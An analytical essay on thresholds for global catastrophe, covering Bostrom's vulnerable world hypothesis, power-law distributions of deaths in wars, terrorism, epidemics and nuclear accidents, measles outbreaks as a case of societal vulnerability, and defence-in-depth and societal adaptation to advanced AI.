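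Shares of the population can be compared across centuries, but a share of the whole world can hide the complete destruction of part of it. The United States, Russia and the European Union have about 935 million people between them. Their deaths would amount to 11 per cent of humanity, which is not enough for Bostrom's first test. They produce a little under half of world output at market prices, so whether the event met his second test would depend on how much the loss damaged everyone else's economy. He could still call it devastation because his definition includes events "at least as bad as" those in the tests, but that would depend more on somebody's judgment of how bad the event was than on the numbers.

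Measuring output captures disasters that wreck the economy without killing many people, but it isn't clear that Bostrom's two tests describe equally bad events. If world GDP halved and nobody died, average income would fall to roughly its level in the 1970s or 1980s. That might not be as bad as 1.23 billion deaths, though it would be terrible, especially for people who are already poor, and the sudden fall would cause far more suffering than the old level of income did. GDP also doesn't measure who bears the loss.

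Duration matters for deaths as well as for output. About 60 million people die every year, so about 1.2 billion die every 20 years without any catastrophe, and a slow enough cause could kill 15 per cent of humanity without raising the number of deaths much in any one year. Kemp and colleagues deal with this by requiring the loss to happen within years or decades.

Mass death and the loss of institutions can also occur separately. Kemp and colleagues define societal collapse as political fragmentation or state failure together with a rapid, lasting loss of capital and of the society's identity. Mass death may follow, but the definition doesn't require it. Medieval Europe lost a quarter to a half of its people to the plague without anything like a collapse. Bostrom and Ćirković list worldwide tyranny as a possible global catastrophe, but a stable tyranny might kill relatively few people and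 keep GDP growing, so it would meet neither of Bostrom's numerical criteria. This is an awkward gap in a threshold meant to help people decide whether to accept much stronger policing and a world government.

None of these measures covers everything that people could lose. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* points out that the destruction of the Earth would also mean the loss of all other species, almost all record of human culture, and all future generations. The weight given to future generations can reverse a decision. The funder Coefficient Giving contrasts two rules of thumb. Minimizing expected deaths would favour preventing a likely war that kills a billion people, while maximizing humanity's long-term potential might favour preventing a much less likely event that nobody survives.

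### Does it matter that the line is arbitrary?

Most people who draw these lines admit that they are rough, and nobody claims that anything changes sharply between 14 and 15 per cent. Kemp and colleagues call theirs "partly arbitrary" and describe them as general heuristics. Stix and colleagues say that none of their boundaries is exact.

Extinction seems to be the only point on the scale of harm where a dividing line marks a real jump. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everybody. Most people think the step from peace to 99 per cent is the bigger one. Parfit thought the step from 99 per cent to everybody was much worse because it would also end all the history that could have followed. Bostrom calculates that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports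 a billion people at a time, the loss includes at least 10¹⁶ future lives. So the objection that harm varies smoothly fails at extinction for anyone who gives weight to people who don't exist yet, though someone who counts only people now alive will see no jump.

But extinction is too high a threshold for many purposes. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticizes Bostrom's bar for existential risk as "incredibly and unnecessarily high" because it relegates planetary-scale historical violence to a lesser category. Bostrom's 2019 threshold for civilizational devastation partly avoids this complaint, though the world wars still fall below it. By setting the threshold below extinction, however, he gives up the only natural dividing line available.

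The best defence of the 15 per cent line is that it is a practical rule for making decisions. Laws let people vote at 18 although nothing special happens in the brain on that birthday, because officials need a rule and 18 is a reasonable place for one. Such a line is good enough if moving it slightly would rarely change the decision. The earlier example of 8,200 attackers can be used to check this for Bostrom's threshold. Reaching 15 per cent would take 150,000 deaths per attack, while 10 per cent would take 100,000 and 25 per cent 250,000. Suppose again that each tenfold step in deaths per attack is equally likely, this time across the six steps from a thousand to a billion. The gap between 100,000 and 250,000 is 0.4 of a step, so moving the line from 10 to 25 per cent would change the verdict in only about 7 per cent of cases.

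To reach the 2008 threshold of 10 million deaths, each of the 8,200 attacks needs to kill only about 1,200 people, compared with 150,000 under Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold. Moving from one threshold to the other would change the verdict in about 35 per cent of cases. Bostrom's choice of 15 per cent over 10 or 25 therefore hardly matters, but the choice between a threshold in the tens of millions and one around a billion matters a great deal and needs a reason.

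His reason supports a lower threshold than the one he sets, at least for surveillance. Suppose occasional region-wide destruction would be enough to justify much more surveillance. Destroying an entire region of 300 million people would kill less than 4 per cent of humanity. His other example, a nuclear holocaust that results from refusing a world government, would probably kill well over 15 per cent. Surveillance and world government are different sacrifices, and there is no reason why the same amount of harm should justify both. Much less harm would justify smaller sacrifices, such as screening the staff of a few laboratories.

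Bostrom's threshold is therefore more useful for identifying when drastic measures are justified than when they are not. Most people would probably accept drastic measures that reliably prevented an event bad enough to count as devastation. A disaster that kills 5 per cent of humanity falls short of the threshold but could also justify drastic measures. Even above the threshold, the case for such measures depends on their being less dangerous than the disaster. A reader who thinks that a world government with total surveillance would probably become a permanent tyranny has grounds to put the line much higher than 15 per cent.

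## How are the death tolls of wars, attacks, pandemics and accidents distributed?

A list of disasters is enough to check the objector's claim that death tolls show no gap between moderate and extreme events. The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson began this kind of counting in the 1940s.

Richardson argued that deadly quarrels of every size, from homicides to world wars, follow the same statistical pattern. Clauset (2019) tested his claims about wars with modern methods in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* and found them largely correct.

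### What a power law is

Adult heights cluster around an average, and no adult is ten times as tall as another. Clauset imagines that American heights have the same average but follow a power law, the pattern Richardson found. Nearly 60,000 Americans would be as tall as the tallest man on record, at 2.72 metres. One would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall. Someone walking past them in random order would see long runs of tiny people and, rarely, a giant who changed the average height of everyone seen so far.

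In a power law, the chance of exceeding a given size is

P(X > x) = (x_min / x)^α

Here X is the death toll of an event, x_min is the smallest toll at which the rule starts to hold, and α is the tail exponent. Suppose x_min is 1,000 deaths. If α is 0.5, 10 per cent of events at or above that toll kill more than 100,000 people and 1 per cent kill more than 10 million. If α is 1.4, only about 0.16 per cent kill more than 100,000, and about one in 400,000 kills more than 10 million. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the formula gives a straight line, which is flatter when α is smaller.

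If α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean. The average toll never settles, however many events the record includes, because an event large enough to move it eventually occurs. Real death tolls must have a finite mean, since no disaster can kill more people than are alive, but the average of a few dozen or a few hundred events can be just as unstable.

### Wars and terrorist attacks

Clauset used a standard list of the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 that caused at least 1,000 battle deaths. The largest is the Second World War, with 16,634,907. To fit a power law he needed a cutoff, x_min, and an exponent. For any given cutoff, the value of α that makes the observed tolls most probable is

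α = n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min)

where n is the number of wars above the cutoff and the x_i are their tolls. The usual method repeats this for each possible cutoff and keeps the one whose curve lies closest to the data. Clauset got a cutoff of 7,061 battle deaths, which leaves 51 wars, and an exponent of 1.53, give or take 0.07. His exponent describes the chance of a toll of about x, which falls one power faster than the chance of a toll above x, so α is 0.53. He also drew artificial sets of wars from the fitted curve. In 78 per cent of them the wars lay at least as far from the curve as the real ones do, so the real wars are a plausible draw from it.

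Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used a longer and rougher record of 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths, including civilians. They estimated ξ, which equals 1/α, at 1.50 for tolls above 25,000, giving α = 0.67. When they scaled each toll up in proportion to today's population, ξ was 1.59, giving α = 0.63.

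They also accounted for the fact that no toll can exceed the world's population, which was 7.2 billion at the time. They transformed the tolls so that ordinary ones hardly change and those near the limit grow towards infinity. A toll of 100 million becomes 100.7 million, while 7 billion becomes about 26 billion. They fitted the curve to the transformed tolls, which have no upper limit, and then converted the result back to get a finite mean. For conflicts that killed the equivalent of at least 145,000 people today, this mean is about 37 million, roughly twice the average in the record, because the fitted curve allows for wars larger than any that have happened.

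Terrorism has a thinner tail. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, studied attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2006. Of these, 9,101 were deadly, killing about four people on average. Above a cutoff of 12 deaths, 547 attacks fit a power law with a published exponent of 2.38, so α is 1.38. The deadliest was the attack on New York on 11 September 2001, which killed 2,749 people according to the database. Under the fitted curve, there was about a one in four chance that at least one of the 547 attacks would kill that many. Clauset and colleagues conclude that severe attacks are not outliers, and that there is no reason to expect them to need a different kind of explanation from small ones. This is close to the objector's claim about gaps, although it concerns a different subject and came 12 years before Bostrom's paper.

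Part of the contrast with wars comes from how people count events. The terrorism database records attacks in different cities separately, so 11 September appears as three attacks, whereas a list of wars counts the Second World War, with its thousands of battles, as one event.

### Epidemics and nuclear accidents

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied their method to 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. From the 25 epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people, they estimated ξ at 1.62, which makes α 0.62. The standard error of ξ is large, at 0.52, and one standard error either way puts α between 0.47 and 0.91.

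Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, measured the intensity of epidemics as deaths per year as a share of the world's population. They used 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, leaving out later ones to see how diseases behave without modern vaccines and treatments. They estimated α at 0.71. The shape of the distribution seemed to stay the same over the centuries, but the number of new epidemics per year varied ninefold. They expect an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza about once in 400 years at the 2000–2019 rate of new epidemics, compared with once in 91 years at the rate around 1918.

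The best-studied accidents are those in nuclear power, measured here by cost. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) covers 174 incidents and accidents since 1946 and estimates the cost of each, counting every death as $6 million. For those after 1980 that cost more than $20 million, it puts α at about 0.55. The published version (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017) gives a range of 0.5 to 0.6 and estimates that Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined.

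| Events | Study | Events in the fit | Cutoff | α |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wars between states, 1823–2003 | Clauset | 51 | 7,061 battle deaths | 0.53 |
| Armed conflicts, AD 1–2015 | Cirillo and Taleb | 331 | 25,000 deaths | 0.67 |
| Terrorist attacks, 1968–2006 | Clauset and colleagues | 547 | 12 deaths | 1.38 |
| Epidemics, 429 BC–2020 | Cirillo and Taleb | 25 | 200,000 deaths | 0.62 |
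| Epidemics, 1600–1945 | Marani and colleagues | 151 | 1 death per million people per year | 0.71 |
| Nuclear accidents after 1980 | Wheatley and colleagues | 59 | $20 million | 0.55 |

Newer work has mostly extended these methods to other data. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) keeps the exponent of 1.53 for wars between states and compares these wars with 264 civil wars from 1946 to 2008, which tended to last longer and kill fewer people. *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026) fits power laws to the deaths in single events in each war and tracks how the exponent changes over 180-day windows.

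### How much of the expected harm comes from the worst events

Suppose that disasters kill anywhere from 1,000 people to 8 billion, roughly everybody, and follow a power law between those limits. If L is the lower limit and H the upper one, the share of all expected deaths that comes from events above some toll t is

share = (H^(1−α) − t^(1−α)) / (H^(1−α) − L^(1−α))

If t is 800 million, a tenth of humanity, and α = 0.5, the powers are square roots and the share is (89,443 − 28,284) / (89,443 − 32), or 68 per cent. With α = 1.4, the same formula gives about 0.3 per cent.

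| α | Average deaths per event | Chance that an event kills over 800 million | Share of expected deaths from such events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (log-uniform) | 500 million | 1 in 7 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 2.8 million | 1 in 1,300 | 68% |
| 0.7 | 270,000 | 1 in 17,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 16,000 | 1 in 890,000 | 14% |
| 1.4 | 3,500 | 1 in 190 million | 0.3% |

At α = 0.5, half of all events kill fewer than about 4,000 people. A few hundred events would probably include none that killed more than 800 million, yet events that large account for two-thirds of the expected deaths. At α = 1.4, ordinary events account for nearly all of the deaths, and the average of past years is a decent guide to the future. This difference is why Cirillo and Taleb object to comparing deaths in pandemics with deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders, since the number of people who fall off ladders will not increase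 a thousandfold from this year to next.

The top row of the table is the log-uniform prior, which Bostrom used for the destructiveness of new weapons. It is the limit of the power law as α goes to zero. Between the limits L and H, the probability density of a power law is

f(x) = α x^(−α−1) / (L^(−α) − H^(−α))

When α is very small, the denominator is close to α ln(H/L). The two αs cancel, which leaves f(x) = 1 / (x ln(H/L)). This density gives every tenfold step the same probability, as the log-uniform prior does. The upper limit is necessary because otherwise the probability would have to be split equally among infinitely many steps.

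Bostrom's prior therefore has a heavier tail than any of the curves fitted to past disasters. His estimate that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5 to 10 per cent depends on that tail. With the same 8,200 attackers, halving it would cut the risk by about 29 per cent if the destructiveness of new weapons followed a power law with α = 0.5, and by about 62 per cent with α = 1.38, the figure for terrorism. Neither exponent was estimated for this purpose, because the studies measure how many people died in actual events, while Bostrom was asking how many people a weapon lets one person kill. His prior expresses ignorance and may be the right one for inventions that nobody has seen, but his pessimism about changing people's motives depends on it more than his wording suggests.

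### How far to trust the exponents

The exponent depends mostly on the few largest events. Cirillo and Taleb tested their estimate for wars by randomly deleting up to a tenth of the conflicts above their threshold, 100,000 times. In more than 99 per cent of the trials ξ, which is 1/α, stayed above 1. It fell below 1 only when the deletions removed most of the very largest conflicts, such as the world wars. So the finding that α is below 1 for wars seems robust, though the exact value of α is less certain.

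Because big wars are rare, it is also hard to tell whether their frequency has changed. Clauset counts a war as large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 such wars between 1823 and 1939 and only 5 between 1940 and 2003, which many people take as evidence of a "long peace". In his simulations, which assume that nothing has changed, a stretch at least that quiet occurs 62 per cent of the time. The present pattern would have to last about another century before statisticians could distinguish it from chance. Cirillo takes the same view in the section on war in *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods.

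The death counts are unreliable. Historians' middle estimate for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China is 13 million deaths, but Cirillo and Taleb say the true number could be a tenth of that. The estimate long relied on tax censuses, whose totals may have dropped partly because the rebellion left fewer officials to do the counting. Historians also group separate wars under one name, as with the Mongol invasions, which went on for generations. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), which includes the work on wars, splits any conflict longer than 25 years into pieces, though Cirillo and Taleb admit that they could as easily have chosen 17.

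Multiplying every toll by the same factor leaves α unchanged, and independent errors tend to cancel out. For epidemics, Cirillo and Taleb varied each toll at random by up to 20 per cent, and ξ stayed above 1 every time. This is a mild test, since their own table puts the 1918 influenza anywhere between 17 and 100 million deaths. Marani and colleagues allowed errors of up to 50 per cent. But neither test accounts for the possibility that chroniclers exaggerated the biggest disasters more than the small ones, which would make the tail look heavier than it is. Cirillo and Taleb's list is also out of date, as it counts 133,500 COVID-19 deaths as of April 2020, and the confirmed toll later passed 7 million.

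The estimate of α also depends on the cutoff. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics. Above a cutoff of about 33,000 deaths, α was 0.344, and it kept rising as he raised the cutoff, whereas a true power law would give roughly the same α at any cutoff. Only the 21 largest epidemics, those above about 350,000 deaths, were consistent with a power law. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the toll follows a bell curve, fitted the whole list better. Corral also simulated log-normal data and showed that they passed the graphical checks Cirillo and Taleb had used as evidence of a power law. Unlike a power law with α below 1, a log-normal always has a finite mean.

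Corral is right that the data don't establish a power law, but the objection doesn't need one, and neither does the worry about the worst events. Cut off at 8 billion deaths, his log-normal still gets 51 per cent of its expected deaths from epidemics that kill more than 800 million. The choice of curve matters more for how often the worst comes. The chance that an epidemic on the list's scale kills 1.23 billion people, Bostrom's threshold, is roughly 1 in 60 by Corral's power law, 1 in 300 by Cirillo and Taleb's fit and 1 in 500 by the log-normal. All three curves describe the same 72 epidemics. (For terrorism, Clauset and colleagues tried a log-normal and could reject it.)

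### Accidents that lie off the curve

The record of radiation released by nuclear accidents does have a gap. Wheatley and colleagues ranked releases on a logarithmic scale, where each whole step means ten times as much radiation. Accidents between magnitudes 2 and 5 follow a power law, and none fall between 5 and 7. Four accidents fall between 7 and 8: Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and Kyshtym, a Soviet accident of 1957. These four are tightly clustered and larger than the power law predicts.

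Wheatley and colleagues call such events dragon-kings, extremes that come from a different distribution than smaller events. They suggest that once an accident passes a certain point, failures set off further failures and nobody can control it. A model with a separate cluster for extreme accidents fits the radiation data significantly better than a single curve (p = 0.04), and it assigns each of the four accidents to that cluster with a probability of at least 94 per cent. However, the fit uses only 15 accidents.

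This is the pattern that the objector says doesn't exist, but it is much weaker in costs. Three Mile Island and Kyshtym released a great deal of radiation without causing comparable damage, and the evidence that the three costliest accidents lie off the curve is only suggestive, with p-values around 0.1. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) concludes more firmly that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon-kings in both radiation and damage. *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks* uses a much larger database of near-accidents and again finds a power law with a separate runaway regime at the top.

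A technology can have a physical threshold, beyond which an accident gets far worse, even though the harm it does to people varies fairly smoothly. An objector who points to smooth death tolls has therefore shown rather little about the hazards that caused the deaths.

### What old disasters say about new inventions

The case for extrapolating rests on a comparison with earthquakes. Small and large earthquakes follow the same curve, and seismologists can learn about the rare large ones from the common small ones because the same physical process produces both. *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009) applies this comparison to terrorism and war.

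Even where the process stays the same, the curves must be extrapolated far beyond the data. If wars keep starting at the historical rate of one every 1.91 years, and Clauset's curve continues up to the present world population, a war with 1.23 billion battle deaths would occur about once in 3,400 years. That toll is 74 times the largest in his data. Changing α by one standard error changes the estimate to 1,600 or 7,300 years. Marani and colleagues extrapolate about as far in a conference abstract, estimating that a pandemic that kills most of humanity should occur at least once in 12,000 years, assuming that a vaccine takes a year. The worst epidemic in their data killed about 6 people in every thousand per year.

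Extrapolation fails for terrorism. The fitted curve implies that an attack that kills 1.23 billion people should happen about once in 8 billion years, nearly twice the age of the Earth. That figure is worthless as a forecast because the curve reflects attacks with guns, bombs and hijacked aircraft, which cannot go on killing after the attack is over. A pathogen that spreads from person to person can keep killing. Nielsen's warning about long quiet periods applies fully here.

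Clauset found no detectable change in how large wars tend to be between 1823 and 2003, although weapons went from muskets to hydrogen bombs and the world's population grew several times over. He calls this "a profound mystery for which we have no explanation". Perhaps politics limits the size of wars more than weapons do. But his method would need another century to confirm the long peace, so it could also miss a growing danger, and the only war on his list in which anyone used nuclear weapons ended within days of the second bomb. Cirillo and Taleb also find no trend, but they warn that people now have the technology to reach the upper limit of 7.2 billion deaths, which no war has come near.

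An exponent can change within a few decades, as it did for nuclear accidents. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the industry improved its training and procedures. The median cost of an accident fell by more than two thirds, but the tail became much heavier. Wheatley and colleagues suspect that better control of complex systems often suppresses small failures but leads to rarer, larger ones, though better reporting of small incidents could explain part of the change.

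### Where this leaves the objection

Recorded death tolls mostly support the objector's claim that there is no gap between lesser and greater disasters, even at Bostrom's threshold. By Cirillo and Taleb's middle estimates, the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period killed 19 per cent of the people then alive, the Plague of Justinian 29 per cent and the Black Death 35 per cent. Bostrom can reply that none of these came from a new invention, that the Chinese wars lasted for decades, and that the ancient figures may be badly wrong.

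Smooth death tolls are weaker evidence that the harms of technologies are also smoothly distributed. The list of epidemics includes diseases as different as plague, smallpox, cholera, influenza and measles, yet their combined tolls form one curve. When Clauset and colleagues split the terrorist attacks into groups, each group followed a power law with its own exponent. A smooth total can therefore hide distinct kinds of cause, and it could hide a few inventions with far heavier tails than the rest.

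More importantly, the heavy tail that removes the gap also makes its absence less reassuring to an objector. If α is between 0.5 and 0.7, at least half of expected deaths come from disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity, so someone who ignored the colours and simply tried to reduce expected deaths would still spend much of their effort on the disasters that worried Bostrom. They would have a reason to relax only if the tail were thin, as it is for past terrorism, but those data are the least informative about what a small group could do with a new weapon.

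## How much of the harm depends on the society rather than the technology?

A death toll depends on both the hazard and the people exposed to it, so it can't show how much of the harm came from the hazard. Nielsen writes that a technology's destructive power is "not purely intrinsic". Fire, for example, is far less dangerous where people have fire-retardant materials, fire engines and building laws. He therefore treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as a claim about whether civilization will pass through a collection of technologies that together make catastrophe almost inevitable. That depends partly on how people govern what they invent.

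In an online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one reader suggested adding Tabarrok's point about earlier balls to the urn metaphor, so that some white balls, such as defensive technologies, lighten the gray and black ones still inside. The reader's example was the past century of medicine, which has lowered the risk of a human-caused pandemic. In the original metaphor, anyone who keeps drawing seems bound to draw a black ball eventually, and the reader worried that this would lead people to restrict science more than necessary.

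If the chance of drawing a black ball is 1 per cent in every decade, the chance of drawing at least one over a thousand years is 63 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent over longer periods. If white balls lighten the rest, so that the chance starts at 1 per cent but falls by a twentieth of its current value each decade, the chance of ever drawing a black ball is only about 18 per cent.

But one technology can also make another more dangerous. Faster DNA synthesis machines would make it easier to build a dangerous pathogen, so Bostrom advises scientists to think twice before developing them. His principle of "differential technological development" is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. The order matters even if every possible technology will eventually arrive. If a new weapon brings a 1 per cent risk of devastation each month until a defence exists, the total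 risk is 21 per cent if the defence takes two years and 11 per cent if it takes one.

European ships are the clearest example of an invention whose colour depended on the society, since they ruined indigenous peoples and made Spain and Britain rich. Bostrom sets them aside because their victims hadn't invented them, but who invented them has no bearing on whether the harm depended on the society. In a note he adds the Easter Islanders, who on Jared Diamond's account helped to ruin themselves by cutting down their trees. Researchers now dispute that account, but if it is right, a practice that was useful on a continent was fatal on a small island.

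### Measles in three populations

In January 1875 the British warship HMS Dido brought the Fijian chief Cakobau home from a visit to Sydney, where members of his party had caught measles. Nobody quarantined the ship. Chiefs came from across the islands to meet him and took the virus home. Fijians had never had measles, and within months about 40,000 of roughly 150,000 people died. Whole villages fell ill at about the same time, which left few people well enough to fetch water, cook or nurse the sick.

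In 1846 a carpenter brought measles from Copenhagen to the Faroe Islands, which had not had the disease since 1781. Peter Panum, a Danish doctor whom the government sent to help, found that none of the old people who had caught measles in 1781 caught it again. Almost everybody else was as unprotected as the Fijians, and about 6,000 of the 7,800 islanders fell ill. Fewer than 200 seem to have died.

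The United States has had a measles vaccine since 1963, but 2025 was its worst year for the disease in more than three decades, with over 2,000 cases and three deaths.

| Outbreak | Defences | Share who caught measles | Share of the population who died |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fiji, 1875 | Almost none | Nearly everyone | 27% |
| Faroe Islands, 1846 | Immunity among the oldest, some medical help | 77% | About 2% |
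| United States, 2025 | Vaccination, isolation of cases, hospitals | Less than 0.001% | Less than 0.000001% |

The death rate from measles in Fiji was about 30 million times the American one, because Fijians were about 150,000 times as likely to catch it and about 200 times as likely to die if they did. Vaccination accounts for most of that gap. The gap between Fiji and the Faroes had nothing to do with vaccines, and food, nursing and the timing of the illness probably explain much of it. Some of it may be biological, since the Faroese descended from people who had lived with measles for centuries, but historians disagree about how much that matters.

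This looks like strong support for the claim that harm belongs to the society. It comes with a complication for anyone who also thinks that harm always varies smoothly. If each person with measles infects R₀ others in a population without immunity, and a share v of the population is immune, each case leads to

R = R₀ × (1 − v)

new ones. For measles R₀ is about 15. With 95 per cent of people immune, R is 0.75, and one imported case leads to about four cases in all before the outbreak dies out. With 90 per cent immune, R is 1.5 and the outbreak grows. The line falls at about 93 per cent. A small change in vaccination can therefore change the outcome a great deal, and the sharp edge belongs to the population, since the virus is the same on both sides of it.

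Measles is also an easy case for the claim. Nobody designed it to get past our defences, and people had lived with it for centuries before researchers isolated the virus in 1954. Someone trying to kill as many people as possible would look for a pathogen to which everybody was as vulnerable as the Fijians were to measles. Vaccine makers work much faster now and had a COVID-19 vaccine within a year, but more than a million people had died by then.

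### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers have a standard way to separate these contributions. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, apply it to threats to human survival:

Risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Risk can be written as hazard times vulnerability times exposure. A hazard is an external source of danger, vulnerability is a weakness that makes a society more likely to give way, and exposure is the contact between the two. An earthquake creates a risk only if buildings or institutions in the earthquake zone can't withstand it. In Fiji, the virus was the hazard, the lack of immunity was the vulnerability, and the arrival of the Dido and the meeting of the chiefs created the exposure. Vulnerability has no unit of measurement, so the formula isn't literal arithmetic, but it means that the risk is zero if any factor is zero. A few weeks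 of quarantine would have protected a population with no immunity by preventing exposure.

Liu and colleagues think that people who study existential risk pay too much attention to hazards. A robust society may survive a cataclysm, while a weak one may slowly collapse after a minor shock. Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some come from leaving something undone, such as failing to build an asteroid defence that existing technology would allow. Others come from careless action, and a few are deliberate. For example, states that keep nuclear forces ready to launch on a warning accept some risk of accidental war in return for stronger deterrence. The economist Kenneth Boulding, whom the paper quotes, observed that if the probability of nuclear weapons going off were zero, they wouldn't deter anybody.

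Some of the weaknesses on the list have little to do with technology. People who distrust their government, for instance, may ignore its instructions in a disaster.

The United Nations disaster office uses a similar idea. According to *What could go wrong?*, a survey of lists of possible crises, the office's 2023 report defined hazards with "escalation potential" as those that could set off a global catastrophe when they combine with matching vulnerabilities and exposures. That definition does not cover a hazard that would be catastrophic whatever the vulnerabilities and exposures. Liu and colleagues allow for one, such as a physics experiment that makes the region around the Earth uninhabitable.

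### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides defences by the stage at which they work. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps it from growing to a global scale. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone, for example because some people live in remote places or have several years of stored food. "Resilience" usually has a broader meaning, but here much of what helps a society absorb a shock and limit its losses counts as response.

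Extinction happens only if all three layers fail, so its probability is a product:

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(it becomes global, if it starts) × P(it kills everyone, if it becomes global)

Suppose, for illustration, that these are 10, 20 and 5 per cent. Their product is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or one in 1,000. Halving any one of them, whatever its size, reduces the product to one in 2,000. Cutting the last from 5 to 2.5 per cent therefore helps as much as cutting the second from 20 to 10.

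Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it's usually best to spend significantly on all three layers. That makes sense if the first improvements to a neglected layer are cheap. But the equality holds only for extinction. Suppose that a contained catastrophe kills a million people, a global one a billion, and extinction all 8.2 billion:

| Change | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
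| None | 1 in 1,000 | 27 million |
| Halve the chance that a catastrophe starts | 1 in 2,000 | 14 million |
| Halve the chance that it becomes global | 1 in 2,000 | 14 million |
| Halve the chance that a global one kills everyone | 1 in 2,000 | 24 million |

Someone who cares mostly about extinction has no reason to prefer one row to another, but someone trying to prevent devastation in Bostrom's sense does, because stored food on a remote island would not prevent 15 per cent of humanity from dying.

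Different threats get past the layers at different rates, which affects how much comfort anyone can take from past disasters. Laboratory accidents might have a 20 per cent chance of starting a catastrophe and a 1 per cent chance of getting past each of the other two layers, for an extinction risk of one in 50,000. An engineered plague might have only a 1 per cent chance of starting, but a 50 per cent chance of becoming global and then a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, for a risk of one in 1,000. The accidents would be 20 times as likely to start a catastrophe but would contribute only about 2 per cent of the total extinction risk. A society could therefore become very good at handling the catastrophes it usually sees and hardly reduce its risk of extinction.

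Some improvements work on every layer. The review *Extinction of the human species* argues that a civilization that deals well with lesser catastrophes will have more resources, coordination and foresight to deal with the worst ones. If better government halved all three factors, the risk would fall to an eighth, and if worse government doubled them, it would rise eightfold. This is why Cotton-Barratt and colleagues list bad global governance as a danger even though it wouldn't kill anyone by itself.

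### Complexity as a source of danger

The idea that white balls lighten the urn assumes that more technology generally makes a society harder to break. David Manheim has proposed nearly the opposite. Under his Fragile World Hypothesis, a certain type of complexity can itself be a source of risk, so a society could fail without drawing a black ball. He thinks this risk gets too little attention because a single dramatic cause is easier to picture than several failures interacting.

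A complex society can be quite safe if its systems have backups that fail independently. Suppose that a society needs 100 separate systems to work, and that each has a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year. The chance that at least one fails is about 10 per cent. With 1,000 systems it is 63 per cent, and with 10,000 it is nearly certain. If each of the 10,000 systems has a backup that fails independently and just as rarely, the chance that some system and its backup both fail is about 1 per cent. But a backup is useless against a flaw that disables both it and the main system.

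Several of the weaknesses that Liu and colleagues describe are of this kind. A solar storm could knock out homogeneous, centralized electricity grids together. Farmers around the world grow the same few staple crops, so an engineered crop disease could destroy much of the food supply. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, security flaws in computer chips used almost everywhere. A defence can also become a weakness if people come to depend on it. For example, if they cooled the climate by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, an interruption could do great harm.

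Fiji shows this too. Measles tended to die out on long sailing voyages because the virus ran out of people on board to infect, and faster ships removed that protection. Isolation had also kept the virus out for so long that nobody on the islands was immune. *No Place to Hide?* finds similar trade-offs in its review of which places would best withstand nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, cyberattacks, pandemics and other global catastrophes. No place does well against all of them. Australia does well against the widest range, but it would still need international trade. Isolation, food self-sufficiency, good government and decentralization all help, but they often conflict with each other.

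Whether invention lightens the urn on balance therefore depends on what people invent and how they connect it. Manheim treats the search for new technologies as a gamble in which each step may bring a large reward or prove fatal. He points out that nobody can work out the best strategy without knowing how the black balls are distributed. Nobody knows how the urn lightens either, so the 18 per cent calculated above only illustrates what steady lightening would achieve.

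### Adapting to advanced AI

Researchers in AI governance have taken up the same question because developers can't count on making every AI system harmless before release. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes adaptation as a cycle in which people identify the risks that AI creates or worsens, work out possible responses, carry them out and measure how well they work. A resilient society can keep repeating this cycle. This is difficult because AI changes quickly, may have large-scale effects and sometimes does harm indirectly, in ways that are hard to trace.

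*Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) uses the term "adaptation-speed problem" for the fact that AI systems can enter workplaces faster than organizations can change how they arrange and govern the work. If a society needs three years to adapt to a new AI system and important new systems arrive every year, its defences will always fit systems that are several generations old. Defences against measles never faced this problem, because the virus changes so little that a vaccine from the 1960s still works.

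The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists measures that societies could take, including screening orders for synthetic DNA, planning responses to AI-assisted cyberattacks, teaching people to judge what they read and see, and keeping humans involved in automated decisions. It describes these as an extra layer behind developers' own safeguards and calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Societies might reduce the harm from AI this way, but nobody yet has results showing how well these measures work, as there are for the measles vaccine.

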